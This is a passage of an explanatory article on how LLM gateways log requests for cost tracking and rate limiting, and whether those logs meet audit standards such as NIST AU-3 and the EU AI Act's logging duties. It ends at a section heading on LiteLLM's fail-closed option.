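# How cost tracking and rate limiting shaped what LLM gateways log

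## What an LLM gateway is, and what billing and audit each need from a log

An LLM gateway is a server that sits between an organisation's applications and the providers that sell access to large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It receives each request from an application, applies the organisation's rules, forwards the request to a provider and returns the answer. Most gateways also log this traffic. Developers built many of the early gateways, in 2023 and after, to count usage, charge it to budgets, enforce quotas and spread load, so the log took the form of a billing record with one row per request and a cost in each row.

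Companies have since connected language models to software that issues refunds, edits files and sends messages. When such a system makes a mistake, the gateway's log is an obvious place for an investigator to look, and vendors now sell it for that purpose. Langfuse offers both a gateway and a product for tracing what applications do. Its guide, *What is an AI gateway?*, lists an audit trail and cost tracking for coding agents among the common uses of its gateway. Whether a log designed for billing can also serve an audit depends on what information each requires.

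### Tokens, keys and the path of one request

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Providers charge for both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, usually at different prices, so the bill for a request depends on the model and on the length of the input and output.

To call a provider, an application needs a key, a secret string tied to a paying account. Anyone who holds the key can spend that account's money. A gateway keeps the provider keys in one place and instead issues its own credentials, called virtual keys. The operator attaches a budget and limits to each virtual key and can cancel one without touching the provider account. Langfuse's survey of the market describes LiteLLM, a common open-source gateway, as offering virtual keys with budgets. The survey recommends against a gateway for a single team with one provider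 and moderate traffic, because it adds a network hop and another system to run. Most gateway customers are organisations that have to divide a shared bill among many teams.

The gateway handles each request in a fixed order. The application sends the text, the name of a model and its virtual key. The gateway looks up the key and checks that it has budget left and has not reached its rate limit, a cap on requests or tokens in a given period. If the request passes, the gateway picks a provider, translates the request into that provider's format where necessary, and replaces the virtual key with the real one. The provider runs the model and returns the answer with a count of tokens read and written. The gateway forwards the answer to the application, calculates the cost from the counts, subtracts it from the budget and writes a row in its log.

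At that point the gateway's part is over. A team can use its logs to answer the question Langfuse phrases as "what did we send and what did it cost", but not to trace the steps inside the application that led to the request. Langfuse sells a tracing product that would fill this gap, so it has an interest in pointing it out, but the order of events above supports the point. The gateway can't log what an application does between two model requests unless that traffic also runs through the gateway.

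### An invented refund

A language model needs other software to carry out actions such as moving money. A developer describes functions, called tools, in the request to the model. The model can reply with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given values, called arguments. The application then runs the function and sends the result to the model in a new request. A program that works in this loop, with the model choosing the next step, is called an agent.

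In an invented example, a business customer of an online shop returns one item from an order worth more than $5,000 and asks for a $48.00 refund. The shop's support agent makes a first model call with 1,200 input tokens, which contain its standing instructions, a description of the refund tool and the customer's message. The model writes 80 tokens to call the refund tool with the order number and the amount 4800, which is correct in cents, but the tool expects dollars. The agent's software runs the tool. Because the order is large enough to cover the amount, the payment system sends the customer $4,800 and reports success. The agent then makes a second model call with 1,350 input tokens (the first 1,200, the 80 the model wrote and 70 for the tool's result). The model writes 40 tokens to tell the customer that the refund is on its way.

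For billing purposes, the shop has used 2,550 input tokens and 120 output tokens, at a cost of a few cents at most. A spend record has to show how much the calls cost, which model handled them and whom to charge. Two rows with the time, model, token counts, cost and virtual key are enough for that. The rows would look almost the same, give or take a token or two, if the agent had refunded $48.00 instead of overpaying by $4,752. They are still complete as billing records, because the shop owes the provider practically the same amount either way.

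An auditor, an insurer or a court would want to know which agent issued the refund and for whom, how much it paid out on which order, when the money left, and who had authorized the agent to pay sums of that size. An accountability record lets an outsider establish these facts without relying on the memory or goodwill of the people involved. It shares some fields with the spend record, such as the time and some kind of identity, but it describes the refund rather than a model request.

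### What an audit record should contain

Auditors of computer systems already have a standard list of what an audit record should contain. It is control AU-3 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reprints the current version in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. The table applies AU-3's six items first to the invented refund and then to the two model calls as a billing system would treat them.

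| AU-3 item | The refund | The model calls, for billing |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | A refund, through the refund tool | A model request |
| When it occurred | The moment the payment system paid out | The time of each call |
| Where it occurred | The shop's payment system | The provider and model that served the call |
| Source | The support agent, following the model's tool call | The application that sent the request |
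| Outcome | $4,800 left the shop's account; $48.00 was due | The provider answered and counted the tokens |
| Identities of people, subjects or objects | The agent, the person or team it acted for, the customer, the order | The virtual key or team to charge |

The right-hand column has an entry in every row, so a log of model requests can meet every item in AU-3 and still contain no record of a refund. Under AU-2, a neighbouring control in the catalogue, each organisation chooses which types of event to log and explains why its selection is adequate for investigating incidents afterwards. A shop that lets an agent pay out money but logs only model requests would have trouble justifying that selection.

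The item on outcomes covers more than success or failure. NIST's discussion of the control, which STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records* reproduces, also includes "event-specific results". In the refund case, the signs of success are misleading. Both model calls succeeded, and the tool did exactly what its arguments specified, so only the specific result, the amount paid, reveals the error.

AU-3 does not explicitly mention arguments or authority, though it is hard to describe this refund or its outcome without the amount. The nearest control for authority is AU-10, on non-repudiation, which calls for "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed an action. The phrase "process acting on behalf of an individual" fits a software agent well. FedRAMP applies AU-3 in service classes B, C and D, but AU-10 only in Class D, which has the longest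 list of controls. However, an optional enhancement to AU-3 limits the personal information in audit records, and a customer's messages are full of it, so keeping every request and response in full is not automatically better.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people answerable for them. The trail should run from the training data through to incidents after deployment. Every entry has a common set of fields, including a timestamp, the system, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model and the deployment, and space for details. Each entry also has a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its content and the previous entry's hash, so anyone who recomputes the chain can tell if an entry has been altered or removed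 from the middle.

This scheme records approvals and waivers as separate events, each with a named owner, a rationale, a scope and any conditions. Suppose a manager at the shop had approved refunds by the agent of up to $100. An investigator would need the record of that approval to show that the agent exceeded its permission when it refunded $4,800, because even a perfect log of the refund would not include the limit.

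The framework covers single actions in less detail. For systems in operation, Ojewale and colleagues list events such as requests and responses, guardrail triggers and incidents, but not tool execution, though they ask that the trail link a model's outputs to the decisions that follow from them. Their demonstration software includes a component that sits in the path of requests, as a gateway does, and stores hashes of each request and response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. Storing hashes protects privacy and saves space, but a hash can only confirm that a copy of the request or response kept somewhere else is genuine. Without that copy, nobody can recover the $4,800 figure. The three also acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes, which people still have to judge.

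### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, requires logging for the systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles are relevant here, though none mentions gateways. Article 12, which the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out in full, requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

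The Act uses "provider" differently from the gateway trade. In the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its authority. A shop that built its own support agent on another company's model could be both. Article 19, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Deployers must also monitor the system and report serious incidents, first to the provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the retention period.

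Article 12 mostly leaves open what the logs must contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other systems, the Act states what the logs are for but not which fields they must include. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a practical guide to the article, notes the lack of specific guidance on which data to record. The 2026 conference paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI systems share high-risk work, even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors falls short of the article, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. This is an argument about what the law ought to require in practice, and no authority has yet had occasion to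 enforce the article. Even a less strict reading demands a lot of a billing log, because a record that omits the amount of a payment would do little to help anyone spot a risk in a system that makes payments.

The duties apply only to high-risk systems, which *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, divides into two groups. The first is AI in products, such as toys and medical devices, that fall under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, where those laws require a third party to assess the product. The second is systems used for listed purposes in the eight areas of Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The shop's refund agent almost certainly belongs to neither group. The entry on essential services, which the civil-liberties group Statewatch reprints in its *Annex I*, covers uses such as credit scoring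 and decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. If a benefits office used a similar agent to decide whom to pay, the same misplaced amount could occur in a high-risk system.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for the Annex I group. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives Annex I systems equivalent protection. In those cases, the requirements of Articles 12 and 19 may be reduced. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt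 unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

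## 2023: what the first gateways were built to do

Five early LLM gateways date from 2023: Helicone, One API, the LiteLLM proxy, MLflow AI Gateway and Cloudflare AI Gateway. Their first logs differed because their developers wanted to solve different problems. Some wanted to divide paid access to OpenAI's models among many users, or to stop a carelessly run job from using up a budget. Others wanted to find out why an application had given a bad answer, or to avoid rewriting their code for each new provider.

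### Reselling access with One API

One API, an open-source gateway by the developer songquanpeng, seems to have taken its user accounts and first rate limit from ordinary web software. Its README from 22 April 2023, *Gin Template* (2023), still describes a general template for building websites, with features including user accounts, access tokens and a limit on web requests. It does not mention language models.

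One API's later summary describes it as an "OpenAI key management & redistribution system". An operator with one OpenAI account could issue virtual keys to many people and cap how much each person used. By May 2023, One API had separate quotas for each user's account and each key. Users of such a system add credit, each model call uses some of it, and the operator has to be able to explain where it went.

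Companies still sell model access this way. APIYI's *Log Query API docs are live* (2026) announces a log service that uses One API's endpoint and field names, and tells customers that the balance shows "how much is left" and the logs show "where it went". To reconcile a bill, a customer requests only type 2 rows.

Type 2 means consumption. pkg.go.dev's *model* (2026), a page from an index of Go code, lists the log types in a descendant of One API, beginning with top-up, consumption, management and system. A top-up row records credit a user has added, and a consumption row records a model call and its charge. Management and system rows presumably cover administrators' actions and events in the gateway itself. The descendant also has types for errors and refunds, and a refund is presumably credit returned to a gateway user.

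The top-up type is the best clue that the log was meant as a ledger, which would record both top-ups and consumption because they raise and lower the balance. A log of model calls would not include top-ups, since adding credit doesn't involve a model.

pkg.go.dev's *model* (2025) sets out the log's columns in another gateway derived from One API. The table below fills in the main ones for the first model call in the invented refund. It assumes that the provider charges $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and that 500,000 units of quota equal one dollar, which is the rate APIYI publishes.

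| Column | What it holds | The shop's first model call |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The kind of event | 2, consumption |
| Username | The account that pays | The shop's support team |
| Token name | The name of the virtual key, which One API calls a token | The support agent's key |
| Model name | The model that the application asked for | The model that wrote the tool call |
| Channel | The operator's connection to a provider | The shop's account with the provider |
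| Prompt tokens | Tokens that the model read | 1,200 |
| Completion tokens | Tokens that the model wrote | 80 |
| Quota | The charge, in the gateway's own units | 1,900, or $0.0038 |
| Content | A short note in free text | "API call succeeded" |

In the sample rows of New API's *Log Module*, the documentation for a descendant of One API, the content column holds only a brief status message in Chinese, like the one in the table. No column holds the prompt or the response, so the row can't record the amount of the refund. New API also records a request identifier, how long the call took and whether the answer was streamed. Both copies of the code are later than 2023, so those columns may have been added after that year.

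The choice of indexes, which make it faster to find rows by the values in particular columns, also points to billing. The derived gateway has indexes for the user, the key name, the channel, username and model together, and time and type together. An operator can quickly add up what a customer spent on a model, or how much traffic went through one provider account. The request identifier, which a support desk or an investigator would need to find a single call, has no index. The same code stores a referral code for every user and a record of who invited them, which makes more sense for a retailer than for a company's IT department.

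According to New API's documentation, users can look up their own log rows, and anyone who holds a key can retrieve the rows for that key without logging in. The summary statistics are the quota used over a chosen period and the requests and tokens in the last 60 seconds. Administrators can delete every row older than a date they choose. A reseller has little use for a row once the customer has accepted the charge, but someone investigating later may find that the rows they need have been deleted.

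A bug report hints that One API tied logging closely to charging. A user sent a request to Google's Gemini through the gateway, and the chat application received the answer, but the gateway's log had no entry for the call and the key's quota did not change. Both would be expected if the software wrote the log row as part of making the charge, though a single report is weak evidence about the design.

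### Recording prompts and responses with Helicone

Helicone came out in March 2023, about a month before the One API README. One of its founders later recalled on the programmers' forum Hacker News that teams could use the first version to "trace requests and responses, track token usage, and debug production issues" (justintorre75, 2025). The founders were promoting a new version at the time, which may have influenced this account.

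Helicone's founders presented it as a logging tool in their launch post, "Open-source logging for OpenAI". PulseAugur's summary of the post, *Helicone.ai launches open-source logging for OpenAI applications*, lists prompts, completions (the model's answers), response times and costs among the things Helicone captured. According to the summary, rate limits for individual users were still only planned. That point is less certain because a language model wrote the summary, though the founders' own account largely confirms the rest.

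Developers connect an application to Helicone by changing the address where it sends OpenAI requests. *Helicone*, an early page in the documentation for LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, describes the benefit as insight into "spend, latency and usage". Helicone's founders called it a logging tool, but tracking costs was evidently part of its appeal.

Helicone differs from One API in what a developer can do with a log entry. Its README, in a version from no later than June 2024, advertises that "every log is a playground". A developer can open an old request, change the prompt and run it again to see whether the answer improves. This requires the whole prompt and the conversation before it, so a One API row, with its token counts and charge, would be useless for this.

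Payload logging would also have recorded more of the invented refund. The model's first response includes the amount, 4800, and the second request contains the tool's result. An investigator with full copies of both could see what the agent asked for and what the payment system returned, but not who authorized the payment.

In the same README's sample code, the application attaches an email address to each request to identify the user and adds a conversation number as a custom property. Helicone could then break down costs and response times by user or conversation, but only if the application supplied the right labels. The sample also limits each user to 100 requests in a 60-second window, using a control that Helicone's developers had added to a product they started as a debugging tool.

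Storing payloads takes far more space than storing counts. Helicone's founders said it had processed 2.1 billion requests and 2.6 trillion tokens by January 2025, which averages about 1,240 tokens per request. That is several kilobytes of text, roughly the size of the first call in the refund example. A One API row for the same request holds a dozen or so short values. The founders wrote that their original system had struggled to process its logs, and that some database queries had slowed from milliseconds to minutes. They rebuilt it with a queue for incoming logs and divided the stored data among several systems. They did not say how much of the trouble came from the size of the payloads and how much from the number of requests.

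By September 2023, Helicone's marketing covered more than logging. Nguyen (2023), in *Helicone*, presented the product as a way to monitor and optimize the use of OpenAI's models. Mintlify has since acquired the company and Helicone is now in maintenance mode, according to Langfuse's *Helicone Integration*, which also invites Helicone users to switch to Langfuse.

### Cost control in MLflow and Cloudflare

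MLflow, an open-source platform for managing machine-learning projects, already had an AI Gateway in August 2023, when its developers published a proposal to let administrators set limits on it. The developers were concerned that a data scientist might write a function that calls a language model once for each row of a table, run it by mistake on an enormous table, and use up the project's budget. Administrators wanted to prevent this without managing separate keys on every provider's website.

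The developers proposed capping requests per minute on each route, the gateway's term for a configured connection to a model. In their example, a route accepts 200 requests a minute, which they estimated would cost about $2. A job running at this limit all day would still cost about $2,880, so the cap would slow accidental spending and give someone time to notice it. Monthly budgets, per-user limits and token limits would come later, if at all.

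A cap of this kind needs only a counter that resets every minute. The gateway can reject the 201st request without storing the previous 200 or identifying who sent them. The developers left usage tracking for a separate proposal, so they planned to control spending before deciding how to record it. MLflow AI Gateway has since added budgets. Hirata explains in *Control LLM Spend with AI Gateway Budget Alerts and Limits* that administrators can now set a spending threshold that triggers an alert or blocks further requests.

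Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, announced the beta of its AI Gateway on 27 September 2023. In its press release, Cloudflare (2023) pitched the product to executives as well as developers, arguing that neither group could understand how their companies were spending money on AI, or how many queries they were making and from where.

Cloudflare described the beta's three main functions in an accompanying blog post. The analytics showed the number of requests and users, the duration of requests and the cost of running an application, across several providers. Caching saved an answer so that the gateway could return it when the same request came in again, which was faster and avoided a second charge. Rate limiting capped the number of requests to control costs and stop excessive or suspicious activity. The gateway logged each request on its way to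 the provider but did not issue virtual keys. Applications sent their own provider keys with each request.

Cloudflare also described a more ambitious future product. Companies would route all their employees' AI traffic through the gateway, log it, and apply rules about who could use what. If an employee pasted a secret key into ChatGPT, the gateway could remove it or block the request. It could also flag suspicious requests for the company to investigate. This plan came closer to accountability than anything in the beta, though it concerned leaks by employees rather than actions by software agents.

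The general release followed on 22 May 2024. By then the gateway had handled more than 500 million requests, according to Cloudflare's *AI Gateway is generally available* (2024). Its analytics now included token counts, and developers could watch requests and errors in real-time logs during development. Cloudflare still planned to add persistent logs, which it expected to charge for. It also planned to add custom metadata, labels like those Helicone's users were already attaching to their requests.

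In the release, Cloudflare also said it wanted to keep logs for longer so that developers could use them to evaluate answers, collect feedback on each response, and eventually train a better model on the results. It called this an "aspirational story". The plan was about improving applications and did not include investigations. A company using the 2024 release could track its costs over time, but if it discovered a mistaken refund months later, Cloudflare might no longer have the requests that led to it.

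### Metering, debugging and LiteLLM's path between them

One API, MLflow AI Gateway and Cloudflare AI Gateway began as tools for measuring and limiting use, while Helicone began as a debugging tool for inspecting individual calls. Their functions overlapped, since Helicone tracked costs early on and Cloudflare soon let developers view individual requests.

The first gateways differed in whether their main job required storing the text of requests. One API can charge for a call, and MLflow can refuse one, without storing any of the prompt. A Helicone user who wants to rerun a failed prompt needs all of it. Cloudflare's case is less clear because a cache has to keep answers for a while, but its charts of requests and costs do not need the text, and the company sold the beta mainly on those charts and on cost control.

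The LiteLLM proxy started with a different aim, which was to make it easier to call several providers. Its developers had a chatbot that relied on Microsoft's Azure service, and they wanted it to try another provider when calls to Azure failed. Each provider expected requests in its own format, so the code filled up with special cases. Ishaan gives this as the reason they built LiteLLM in *An open-source library to simplify LLM completion + embedding calls*, and does not mention billing. The library accepts every request in OpenAI's format and translates it for the provider.

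The proxy, which made the library available as a server, followed on 12 August 2023. Ishaan announced it on Hacker News (ij23, 2026). At launch, it offered a single format for more than 50 models, a fallback when one of them failed, caching, and a count of tokens and spending for each model. It sent requests, responses and errors to other services for logging, including Helicone, another gateway.

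Another of those services was Supabase, which provides hosted databases. LiteLLM's *Supabase Tutorial* shows users how to create the table that receives the logs. Each row has the model, the full list of messages, the full response, the end user, the status, any error, the response time and the total cost. The tutorial is undated, but the proxy already supported Supabase in August 2023. The table is almost the reverse of One API's. It keeps the text of the conversation and records both failed and successful calls, but it has no columns for the key or token counts, and a reader would have to find the token counts in the stored response. The tutorial still presents the table as a way to "see total spend" across providers, so a team could debug a call and check its cost from the same row.

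The proxy could not yet enforce a budget. The README that LiteLLM (2023) published six days after the launch lists planned work, including rate limits for each user, spending controls for each project, a way to create keys, and a database to match each key to its project. The developers also planned to store each project's spending where the proxy could quickly check it against the limits. At launch, operators gave the proxy their own provider keys. One API's users already had nearly everything on the list in some form.

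LiteLLM's developers built much of it within four months. At the end of October, LiteLLM's server still sent its logs to an outside service, by then Langfuse. In mid-December, Ishaan told another Hacker News user that the proxy saved its rate limits in a database, and linked to the documentation on virtual keys. A later introduction from LiteLLM lists the common format, load balancing between models, and cost tracking with virtual keys, but no longer lists logging. LiteLLM had joined the gateways that metered usage, and kept keys and limits in its own database, while its users could still send prompts and responses to a separate debugging tool.

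## How a gateway counts tokens, charges budgets and enforces limits

A gateway has to accept or reject a request before its cost is known, because the cost depends on how much the model writes. It can charge the correct amount only after the model finishes. Many of the mechanisms that LiteLLM and other gateways have added since 2023 deal with the period between accepting a request and charging for it.

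### One request, from key to log row

Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe the gateway at PayPal, which serves more than 12,000 developers and handles about 200 billion tokens a day. It follows much the same path as LiteLLM, from looking up the virtual key to writing a log row. For the first model call in the refund example, the metering along the way would go as follows:

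1. The gateway reads the budgets and rate limits of the user, team or application that owns the key, and the running totals to compare them with.
2. It estimates how many tokens the call will use. It can count the 1,200 input tokens fairly closely from the text, but for the output it has to guess or use the cap that the application set.
3. It chooses a deployment, which is a model running in a particular provider account and region.
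4. After forwarding the request, it reads the provider's usage figures: 1,200 tokens read and 80 written.
5. It multiplies these counts by the deployment's prices.
6. It adds the tokens and the cost to the running totals and writes the log row.

The order varies a little. PayPal's gateway, for example, settles on a provider and obtains its credential before checking what the caller has spent.

The checks use running totals because adding up a month of log rows for every request would be slow. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes a setup in which the proxy keeps current spending in Redis, a fast in-memory store that all copies of the proxy share, and reconciles it with the database in the background. The gateway can therefore accept or refuse a request without reading the log. The log rows are mainly used to explain the bill, though LiteLLM also uses them to calculate the opening total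 when an operator adds a new budget window.

### Pricing the tokens

Input and output are not the only classes of token with their own price. PayPal's gateway also prices tokens read from a cache, tokens written to a cache, and tokens written to a cache that keeps them for longer. The cost of a request is the sum over the classes:

cost = Σₖ nₖ × pₖ

Here nₖ is the number of tokens in class k and pₖ is the price for that class. If prices are in dollars per million tokens, the result is in millionths of a dollar, the unit PayPal's gateway uses for its totals.

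The table prices the two model calls behind the refund at an illustrative $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| | Input tokens | Input cost | Output tokens | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 1,200 | $0.00360 | 80 | $0.00120 | $0.00480 |
| Second call | 1,350 | $0.00405 | 40 | $0.00060 | $0.00465 |
| Both calls | 2,550 | $0.00765 | 120 | $0.00180 | $0.00945 |

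A provider can cache the beginning of a prompt and charge less when the next request starts with the same text. Agents benefit because each call repeats the conversation so far. If the provider charged $0.30 per million to read the 1,200 repeated tokens in the second call from its cache, that call would cost $0.00141 instead of $0.00465, although the model would still read 1,350 tokens. A log of only the total input would not show why the charge was lower. On PayPal's best coding workloads, the cache hit rate reached 96%, so cached tokens can account for most of an agent's input.

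Some prices depend on more than the type of token. PayPal's gateway can apply a higher rate when a prompt is over a certain length. According to its release notes, LiteLLM's release candidate *v1.101.0rc1* adds off-peak prices for set hours of the day and a fee of $12 per 1,000 web searches for certain models on Amazon's cloud. To apply these prices, the gateway needs the time of the request and the number of searches, but not what the model searched for.

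PayPal's gateway fixes the cost of each request when the request finishes, so later price changes do not alter earlier charges. A missing price is harder to notice, because the multiplication still works and gives zero. According to LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking*, the proxy then writes a row with a cost of $0, but also logs a warning that names the missing price.

### Charging a budget

In LiteLLM, an operator can set a budget for a key, a user, a team, a member of a team, an agent's session or an end customer. Most budgets have a window, after which the total spent resets to zero. On a virtual key, a daily window resets at midnight UTC and a 30-day window resets on the first of the month. LiteLLM added support for several windows on the same key in *v1.83.10* (release notes, April 2026). With limits of $10 a day and $100 a month, a faulty program can spend only a tenth of the monthly budget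 before someone can investigate the next day.

PayPal's gateway keeps one total for each person, model and window. A budget can cover any group of models, and the gateway adds up the relevant totals and divides by the limit to calculate how much of the budget a person has used. For example, a developer who has spent $120 on one large model and $90 on another has used 105% of a $200 monthly budget that covers both. The gateway then refuses further requests for those two models but still accepts requests for cheaper ones.

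Because the totals are separate for each model, an administrator can define a new group of models mid-month and set a limit that counts money already spent, without going back to the individual requests. New budgets in LiteLLM also count earlier spending. If a team member has spent $500 without a budget and an administrator then sets one of $100, the proxy rejects that person's next request.

When a budget runs out, LiteLLM can send the request to another model that is still within budget instead of refusing it. The application then gets an answer from a model it did not request, at a different price. The spend record has to identify the model that served the call, and LiteLLM also keeps the name of the requested model so that an operator can see how much traffic was rerouted.

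### Rate limits and load balancing

Applications need to distinguish a rate limit from a spent budget. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, quotes Microsoft's rule that its Azure gateway returns error code 429 to a caller over the rate limit and 403 to a caller over a longer-term quota. The 429 clears within a minute, but the 403 can last for the rest of the day or month, so an agent that retries after every error will keep failing.

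The simplest method of rate limiting is a fixed window, a counter that resets to zero at the start of each minute. Its weakness is that a program can use up two windows' limits in quick succession. With a limit of 60,000 tokens per minute, a program could use 60,000 at 12:00:59 and another 60,000 at 12:01:00, or 120,000 tokens in about two seconds.

A sliding window avoids this by always covering the last 60 seconds. *HiveMind* (2026), a design for a proxy that schedules many agents at once, records a timestamp for each request. When the number of timestamps from the last minute reaches the limit, the next request waits until the oldest timestamp expires.

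The third common method, the token bucket, is older than language models. Its "tokens" are permits, though in an LLM gateway one permit usually stands for one token of text. A bucket that holds 60,000 permits and refills at 1,000 per second allows a burst of 60,000 tokens and then a steady 1,000 per second. In the two seconds around 12:01, the program above could use about 62,000 tokens instead of 120,000. It could still use nearly 120,000 over a whole minute if the bucket was full at the start, so an operator who wants smoother traffic needs a smaller capacity.

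An error message in *Reaching 1mio token count limit with parallel api calls*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, appears to come from a limit that refills continuously. OpenAI had refused a request for 3,824 tokens because the customer had used 999,247 of a limit of 1,000,000, and told the customer to try again in 184 milliseconds. The request was 3,071 tokens too large. A limit of a million tokens per minute refills at about 16,667 tokens per second, so 3,071 tokens take 184 milliseconds. With a fixed window, the wait would have depended on when the minute ended.

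agentgateway also calls its budgets token buckets, but lets the operator choose how often they refill, such as hourly or daily. If a daily refill restores the whole allowance at once, the bucket behaves much like a fixed window that lasts a day.

To balance load, a gateway needs the same kind of counter for each deployment instead of each customer. Suppose a company has two deployments of one model, each with a provider limit of 100,000 tokens per minute. One has used 95,000 this minute and the other 40,000. A request that may need 9,200 tokens fits only on the second. In the HiveMind design, the proxy also reads the remaining allowance that many providers report with each response, and pauses agents when that allowance runs low.

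### Why requests can slip past a limit

The most obvious difficulty is that the gateway can't know in advance how long the answer will be. A model asked for a refund decision might write 80 tokens or 2,000, and the application's output cap, if there is one, only sets the maximum. According to Bertram's account of Azure's gateway, unless an operator turns on prompt estimation, the gateway may forward a request that exceeds the limit, detect the excess only from the response, and block only later requests.

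The uncertainty grows with each step an agent takes. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same agent can use more than ten times as many tokens on one run of a task as on another. One reason is that the model rereads the conversation on every call, so text added early in a run adds to the cost of each later call. Agents also systematically underestimated their own token usage when they predicted it before starting a coding task, in tests reported in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026).

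A budget for a single request doesn't limit the total spending of a long run, so LiteLLM also lets operators cap a whole session, for example at 25 model calls or $5.00. The proxy can enforce this cap only if the agent's software attaches the same identifier to every call in the session. The identifier's purpose here is to limit spending, but an investigator could also use it to link the two refund calls.

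Streaming causes a different problem. Many applications show an answer as the model writes it, so the provider sends it in pieces and reports usage at the end. If the user closes the window halfway, the usage figures may never arrive. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists this among the gaps that cost-tracking software can't detect by itself. Bertram warns that on Azure the counts for a streamed answer can be empty even when nothing goes wrong, unless the application asks for them.

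PayPal's developers found that their first gateway, which queued usage records in memory, lost some of them when a client disconnected early, the queue filled up or the server shut down. They moved the records into the access log of the underlying proxy server, which writes an entry even for an interrupted stream. They did this because the records determine how much each department pays, but the change would also help anyone who later had to find out whether a call took place.

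Requests that arrive together can exceed a budget even when the usage figures are accurate. In an April 2025 copy of LiteLLM's code, a check refuses a request if recorded spending has already reached the budget. Suppose a key has a budget of $1.00 and has spent $0.99. If the shop's agent makes its $0.0048 calls one at a time, the gateway accepts three and refuses the fourth. If 50 such calls arrive at the same moment, each check reads $0.99, the gateway accepts all of them, and spending reaches $1.23. The code of liter-llm, another gateway library, describes even its "hard" limit as best-effort under concurrent load, because the library records the cost after the response.

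Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets, from public reports on 21 software projects. Because Khan searched specifically for overruns, the collection can't be used to estimate how common they are. In the wider catalogue, 11 cases involved a race of this kind, with several agents drawing on one budget. In an experiment that reproduced the race, a badly synchronized counter allowed overspending in all 30 trials, while a counter that accepted only one update at a time never did.

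A gateway that runs as several copies needs all of them to share a counter. Azure's gateway keeps separate counts in each region, so a second region in effect gets a second allowance. LiteLLM's copies share their counts through Redis, but if Redis fails, each copy falls back on its own count by default. A key limited to two requests per minute could then make two per minute through each copy. A LiteLLM proxy without a database logs a warning at startup and keeps serving requests without enforcing dollar budgets.

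### Reserving the cost in advance

A gateway can prevent many overruns by reserving money before it forwards a request. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a reservation from a simple check. A check rejects a request that does not fit the budget but reserves no money for one that does, so a second request can pass the same check a moment later. A reservation deducts the maximum cost at once and corrects the total when the actual cost is known. If 50 calls run at the same time, the gateway can therefore account for what the first 49 might spend before it admits the fiftieth.

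*Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (2026) applies the same idea to capacity. A request's input tokens plus its output cap must fit within the customer's remaining allocation, and the gateway reports the actual usage when the request finishes. When customers compete for capacity, the system also turns away the lowest-priority requests.

LiteLLM's *[Beta] Separate ITPM / OTPM Rate Limits* gives the example of a deployment limited to 100,000 output tokens per minute. The application sets no output cap, so the proxy reserves 25,000 tokens, a quarter of the limit. The model then generates 150 tokens, and the proxy releases the other 24,850. Until then, the deployment has room for only three more such requests, even if their answers are short. If a response includes no usage data, the proxy keeps the whole reservation until the minute ends.

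Operators can give LiteLLM a better estimate of each model's output length. The documentation recommends a figure around the 95th percentile of what the model usually writes. If the estimate is too high, LiteLLM blocks requests that would have fit within the limit, and if it is too low, LiteLLM lets too many through at once.

A reservation can lead to a refusal that looks wrong to the customer. *OpenAI request hit 429 when rate limit is not reached*, a thread on Microsoft's support site, explains that Azure counts the prompt and the output cap against the rate limit when a request arrives, but bills for the tokens the model processed. A customer who compares the limit with the bill will see plenty of unused capacity. In an example from APIYI, the reseller described earlier, the gateway refuses a request because it tries to deduct about 155 million units of quota before forwarding it, and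 the customer has only about 50 million. At APIYI's published rate, the possible charge is about $310 and the customer's balance is about $100.

Khan's default method, which estimates tokens from the length of the text and adds a margin, reserved four to six times the actual cost. Using a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds to each call. Neither method sets a true maximum for reasoning models, because providers charge for the hidden text these models write before they answer, and according to Khan the output cap does not always limit that text.

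### LiteLLM's fail-closed option

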